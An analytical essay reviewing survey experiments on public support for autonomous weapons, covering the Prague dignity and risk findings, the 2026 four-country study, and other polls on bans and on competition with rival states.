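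The researchers could not vary dignity as they had varied risk, because the dignity objection, if sound, applies to every autonomous weapon. A month after the experiment, they instead measured concern for dignity among 836 of the same respondents. Respondents rated their agreement that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a prison system that planned to let an autonomous machine carry out executions, and rated whether this would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each person's score was the average of the three ratings.

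People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is only a correlation, and it may partly result from how the scores were measured. Someone who agrees that only humans should kill humans has almost stated a preference for the human pilot, whatever they think about dignity, though the statement about terrorists has nothing to do with machines. Respondents had also made their choice a month earlier and may have answered in line with it. The correlation was not significant when the researchers weighted the sample, or in the two groups where the remote-controlled drone was riskier. The researchers take the result in those two groups as a sign that people set dignity aside when civilians' lives are at stake.

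The survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity more directly. Seventy-one per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the program in an autonomous drone and being killed by the pilot of a remote-controlled one. Yet 41% thought that killing by the program was less ethical. These respondents were more likely to prefer the pilot, while views about dignity made no difference to which one people preferred.

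So a large minority has a moral objection but does not express it in the lawyers' terms. In the main experiment, nobody in the control group used the word "dignity" to explain their choice or mentioned treating people as objects. Respondents wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", or that "humans have compassion, computers don't". The second remark is close to Heyns's argument, so respondents may share some of his reasoning without using his vocabulary. They may also find it strange to compare two missile strikes by how dignified a death each causes.

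Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, notes that there is limited evidence of how violations of dignity affect public attitudes. He and his colleagues have run an experiment in the United States and Israel that varies how words and pictures present the targets of a drone strike, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. Varying the portrayal could show whether dehumanising the targets causes support to change, rather than only whether the two are correlated.

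The Prague researchers also tried to compare how eight beliefs about the two drones influenced people's choices. Beliefs about errors, military effectiveness and ethics were linked to those choices, while beliefs about cost, accountability, moral responsibility, dignity and whether leaders would use force more freely were not. But this analysis used only about 160 people. If 7% of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the main experiment, that is about 11 people, far too few to rule out an influence from the other five beliefs.

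### Would a ban lose public support?

*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that restrictions on autonomous weapons may be unsustainable in the long run. It predicts that if the weapons prove better than human-operated ones at telling civilians from targets, "the public will support them".

The experiment supports part of this prediction. A majority of respondents chose the more accurate machine despite their earlier preference for a human. But the prediction requires the machine to be better, since opinion barely changed when it only matched the human pilot. People must also believe that the machine is better. Respondents saw no competing figures, whereas in a real dispute armies and manufacturers would publish favourable data, campaigners would contest them, and a single filmed mistake might influence opinion more than the data or the criticism.

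A person might also want this commander to use the more accurate drone and still support a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because they fear what other governments would do with them or expect wars to become easier to start. In *Atomic Aversion*, Americans who opposed a nuclear strike did so mainly because it might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. A scenario about one village in Nigeria gives respondents little reason to think about precedents, and the researchers did not ask whether they supported a ban.

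The experiment did not tell any group that the autonomous drone was the riskier option, although the control group's guesses suggest that many people assume it is. Such a version would have shown whether people reject an autonomous drone for being riskier as readily as they reject a human-piloted one. It would also have been more relevant to current policy, since the researchers say that no existing technology can distinguish lawful targets as well as humans can.

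The sample's makeup is more of a problem for the exact percentages than for the large shift, which remained after weighting. The researchers set quotas for gender and party, but 63% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 48% of Americans in the census figures they cite, and independents were under-represented. Their next experiment examined whether people outside the United States would respond in the same way.

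The researchers do not conclude that a ban is pointless, because the technology may never outperform human judgment and some of the aversion seems not to depend on how well the machines perform. They advise campaigners to combine arguments about errors with arguments about the immorality of automated killing. Warnings about indiscriminate machines may win support quickly, but campaigners who rely on them alone could lose that support if the machines improve.

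They did not test any campaign messages, so the advice is a reasonable inference from what affected people's choices. But their results also suggest that the choice of moral argument matters. An appeal to human dignity would rely on a difference that 71% of respondents did not see. The plainer claim that a human being should make the decision to kill is closer to what respondents wrote in their own explanations.

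## The 2026 experiment: the United States, Brazil, Germany and China

The Prague researchers extended their third experiment beyond the United States, comparing respondents there with others in Brazil, Germany and China. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues published the results as *Mind over Metal* in *International Studies Quarterly* in February 2026. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The risk information affected support similarly in all four countries, while the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Support was highest in China.

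The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Four countries and several versions of a text allow dozens of comparisons, and a few will look striking by chance. Preregistration makes it harder to choose those afterwards and present them as findings.

### Americans and terrorists

Nearly all earlier experiments on autonomous weapons had used American respondents, who may not react as other people do. Horowitz, for example, found that Americans supported the weapons more when they protected troops. Alparone and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, ran experiments on ordinary drone strikes in Italy, Poland and Germany, and found that the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly affect support for the strikes compared with conventional operations. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural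 narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, had surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States, but they studied the stories people know about armed AI rather than what would change their support for it.

Another concern was that many scenarios, including the 2023 one about Boko Haram, involved terrorists. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the new study, warns that such targets "may artificially increase approval". People may care less about how a terrorist dies, or feel that terrorists have given up the consideration owed to soldiers.

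This is a more serious problem for experiments that ask whether people approve of a strike than for the 2023 experiment, which asked people to choose between two drones. Terrorist targets could have distorted that choice only if people care less about whether a human or a machine decides to kill when the target is a terrorist.

### A similar response to risk

The 2026 result suggests that people outside the United States share the sensitivity to risk seen in the 2023 experiment. Brazil, Germany and China differ widely in wealth, political system and military history, so an explanation specific to American culture now looks weak.

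People in two countries can respond similarly to the same information and still hold very different opinions. Suppose the information raises support from 10% to 40% in one country and from 35% to 65% in another. The effect is 30 points in both, but most people end up opposed in the first country and in favour in the second. The Peace Research Center Prague summary gives the direction of the results but not their size, so it does not show whether reassuring information produced majority support for the weapons in any country.

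Similar responses do not show that people share a moral view. One respondent may care about targeting errors because they kill innocent people, and another because they waste missiles or turn the local population against the army, but both would support a more accurate weapon. Two countries could also have the same average response but very different numbers of people who remain opposed whatever the risk.

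A difference between two countries' responses is also harder to detect than either response alone, because the estimate contains the sampling error of both. A finding of "similar" responses is therefore stronger evidence against large differences than against small ones.

### Who the enemy is

Support did not differ significantly according to whether the enemy was a terrorist group or a state. This suggests that the use of terrorist targets in the earlier experiments did not greatly inflate approval.

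But the two enemies differ in ways that could offset each other. A state's soldiers may be conscripts with little choice about fighting, which might make people more reluctant to let a machine kill them. A state's army can also shoot back or jam the radio link to a remote-controlled drone, which gives people a military reason to prefer autonomy. If these two considerations were about equally strong, the experiment would find no effect even though respondents cared about both.

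The state in the scenario was also an aggressor. Respondents could see either enemy as in the wrong, so the result is of little use for predicting attitudes to a war in which their own country attacked first. It also doesn't show how people would view autonomous weapons if they were the target. In a 2015 Open Roboethics Institute poll, described in the survey review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 71% wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by the remotely operated kind. People may therefore prefer a human decision even when they imagine themselves as the target, though by a smaller margin.

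### Why support was highest in China

An older poll, from late 2018, gives a different ranking. The figures below come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). The "unsure" column is the remainder after subtracting supporters and opponents.

| Country | Supported | Opposed | Unsure | Opponents who said machines should not be allowed to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
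| United States | 24% | 52% | 24% | 70% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | 18% | 54% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 14% | 70% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Brazil had the highest share of supporters, with or without the undecided. China had larger shares of both supporters and opponents than the United States. Multiplying the last column by the share of opponents gives the share of all respondents who made the moral objection: about 40% in China, 36% in the United States, 50% in Germany and 25% in Brazil.

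Opinion in China may have changed since 2018, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Ipsos gave respondents no scenario and no information about errors, and its Chinese and Brazilian samples were richer and better connected than the general population. The four countries do not cover the full range of opinion. In the 2018 poll, 50% of Indians supported the weapons and 78% of Turks opposed them. In the next wave, covered in Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), India was the only one of 28 countries where supporters outnumbered opponents.

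A more recent survey does find higher support in China. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Brazil, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7. Hawkishness means willingness to accept military force, and principled opposition means agreeing, for example, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms.

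| Country | Autonomous lethal system is appropriate | AI benefits society | Hawkishness | Principled opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.31 | 4.55 | 4.89 | 5.44 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.02 | 5.79 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.24 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.30 | 5.37 |

Optimism about AI is probably part of the explanation. Across the nine countries, it predicted support for military AI better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. For each extra point of perceived benefit, average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher. At that rate, China's lead over the United States in optimism would account for about 0.3 points of the 0.5-point gap in overall support. This is a correlation, so enthusiasm for the army's technology could equally make people more positive about AI.

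Support was as high in Taiwan, a democracy that China threatens, as it was in China. Some Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise their government's weapons, but the Taiwanese result suggests that this is not the only reason for the high support. Hawkishness cannot be the whole explanation either, because Taiwanese respondents were much less hawkish than Chinese ones.

The averages are less reliable than they look. Jungherr and colleagues warn that they can be compared only approximately across countries, because people in different countries may use the scales differently. In China, the average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is "morally unacceptable" was 4.98, the same as the average rating for the appropriateness of the autonomous system. Some respondents may tend to agree with whatever they read, or may see a "defense system" as something other than a lethal autonomous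 weapon. Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI lay between countries, and individual Chinese respondents differed from one another far more than the average Chinese respondent differed from the average American.

### Moral objections that depend on outcomes

The autonomous lethal system was the least accepted of the six uses in every country. Support fell by 0.65 points in Germany, 0.52 in the United States and 0.42 in China when the AI carried out attacks by itself instead of suggesting them. The preference for human control that the Prague researchers found among Americans thus also appears in China, though it is weaker there.

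Principled opposition had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together. It predicted clearly lower support for the autonomous lethal system alone, but optimism about AI was still about four times as strong a predictor. The link with principled opposition might have been stronger if the question had described an attack instead of a defence.

Americans' average agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet their average rating of a system that does so was slightly above the midpoint. Many people seem to accept the principle without applying it strictly, so a poll that measures agreement with it will overstate how many people reject every such weapon.

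Jungherr and colleagues measured only objections to the machine's role itself. Other moral objections depend on what the weapon does. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify attitudes by whether a person holds the view as a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent features or its results. In a 2020 working paper with the same title, they had named four types of reaction: "moral instinct", "moral outcome", "operational outcome" and "technology skeptics". Someone who thinks a machine must never kill fits the first type, while someone who opposes the weapons because they expect more civilian deaths fits the second and may hold that view with just as much conviction.

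Their two surveys of Americans showed that moral conviction was common, that people opposed the weapons for different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This complicates the question behind *Mind over Metal*, which the Prague centre summarises as whether opposition reflects "deeply rooted moral objections or more flexible judgments", because opposition can reflect both. A Brazilian or German who accepts the weapon after reading that it will spare civilians has changed their opinion of it, perhaps without changing any moral belief.

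It is still unclear how much safer the weapon would have to be. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a trial in May to measure the smallest improvement that would win people's support for autonomous weapons or AI judges. The results would help explain why the size of the safety advantage made so little difference in the 2023 experiment.

### Rivals who build the weapons

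Public support for autonomous weapons can depend on whether other countries are developing them, which the Prague experiment did not test. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons for wars with other countries and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations were developing them first. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

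This is consistent with the finding that the enemy's identity made no significant difference, because the Prague researchers varied whom the weapon would be used against, while Gallup varied who else would have it. A person can think it equally wrong to use an autonomous weapon on terrorists and on soldiers, and still want their country to own one if a rival does, for fear of falling behind.

People can also support developing a weapon without supporting its use. ITIF's *2026 AI Public Opinion Memo* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents in an American poll supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while only 21% favoured deployment. Some of the supporters in Gallup's survey may have wanted the weapons only as a deterrent or a precaution.

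*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, also provides experimental evidence for the effect of competition. The researchers surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some that other countries were already developing such weapons. Support rose whether those countries were rivals or allies. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to the weapons. But an ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so respondents may also have taken the news as a sign that the weapons work, or that respectable countries find them acceptable.

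The information about competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. These results are compatible, because people may want no country to have the weapons but not want their own to be the only one without them. A treaty that binds rivals would prevent that imbalance. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% of Americans wanted their government to work for an international ban, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it.

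The University of Maryland survey behind this figure, from the summer of 2025, gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before asking for their decision. Support for a ban was down from 81% in 2024, but a large majority still favoured one after hearing the case against it.
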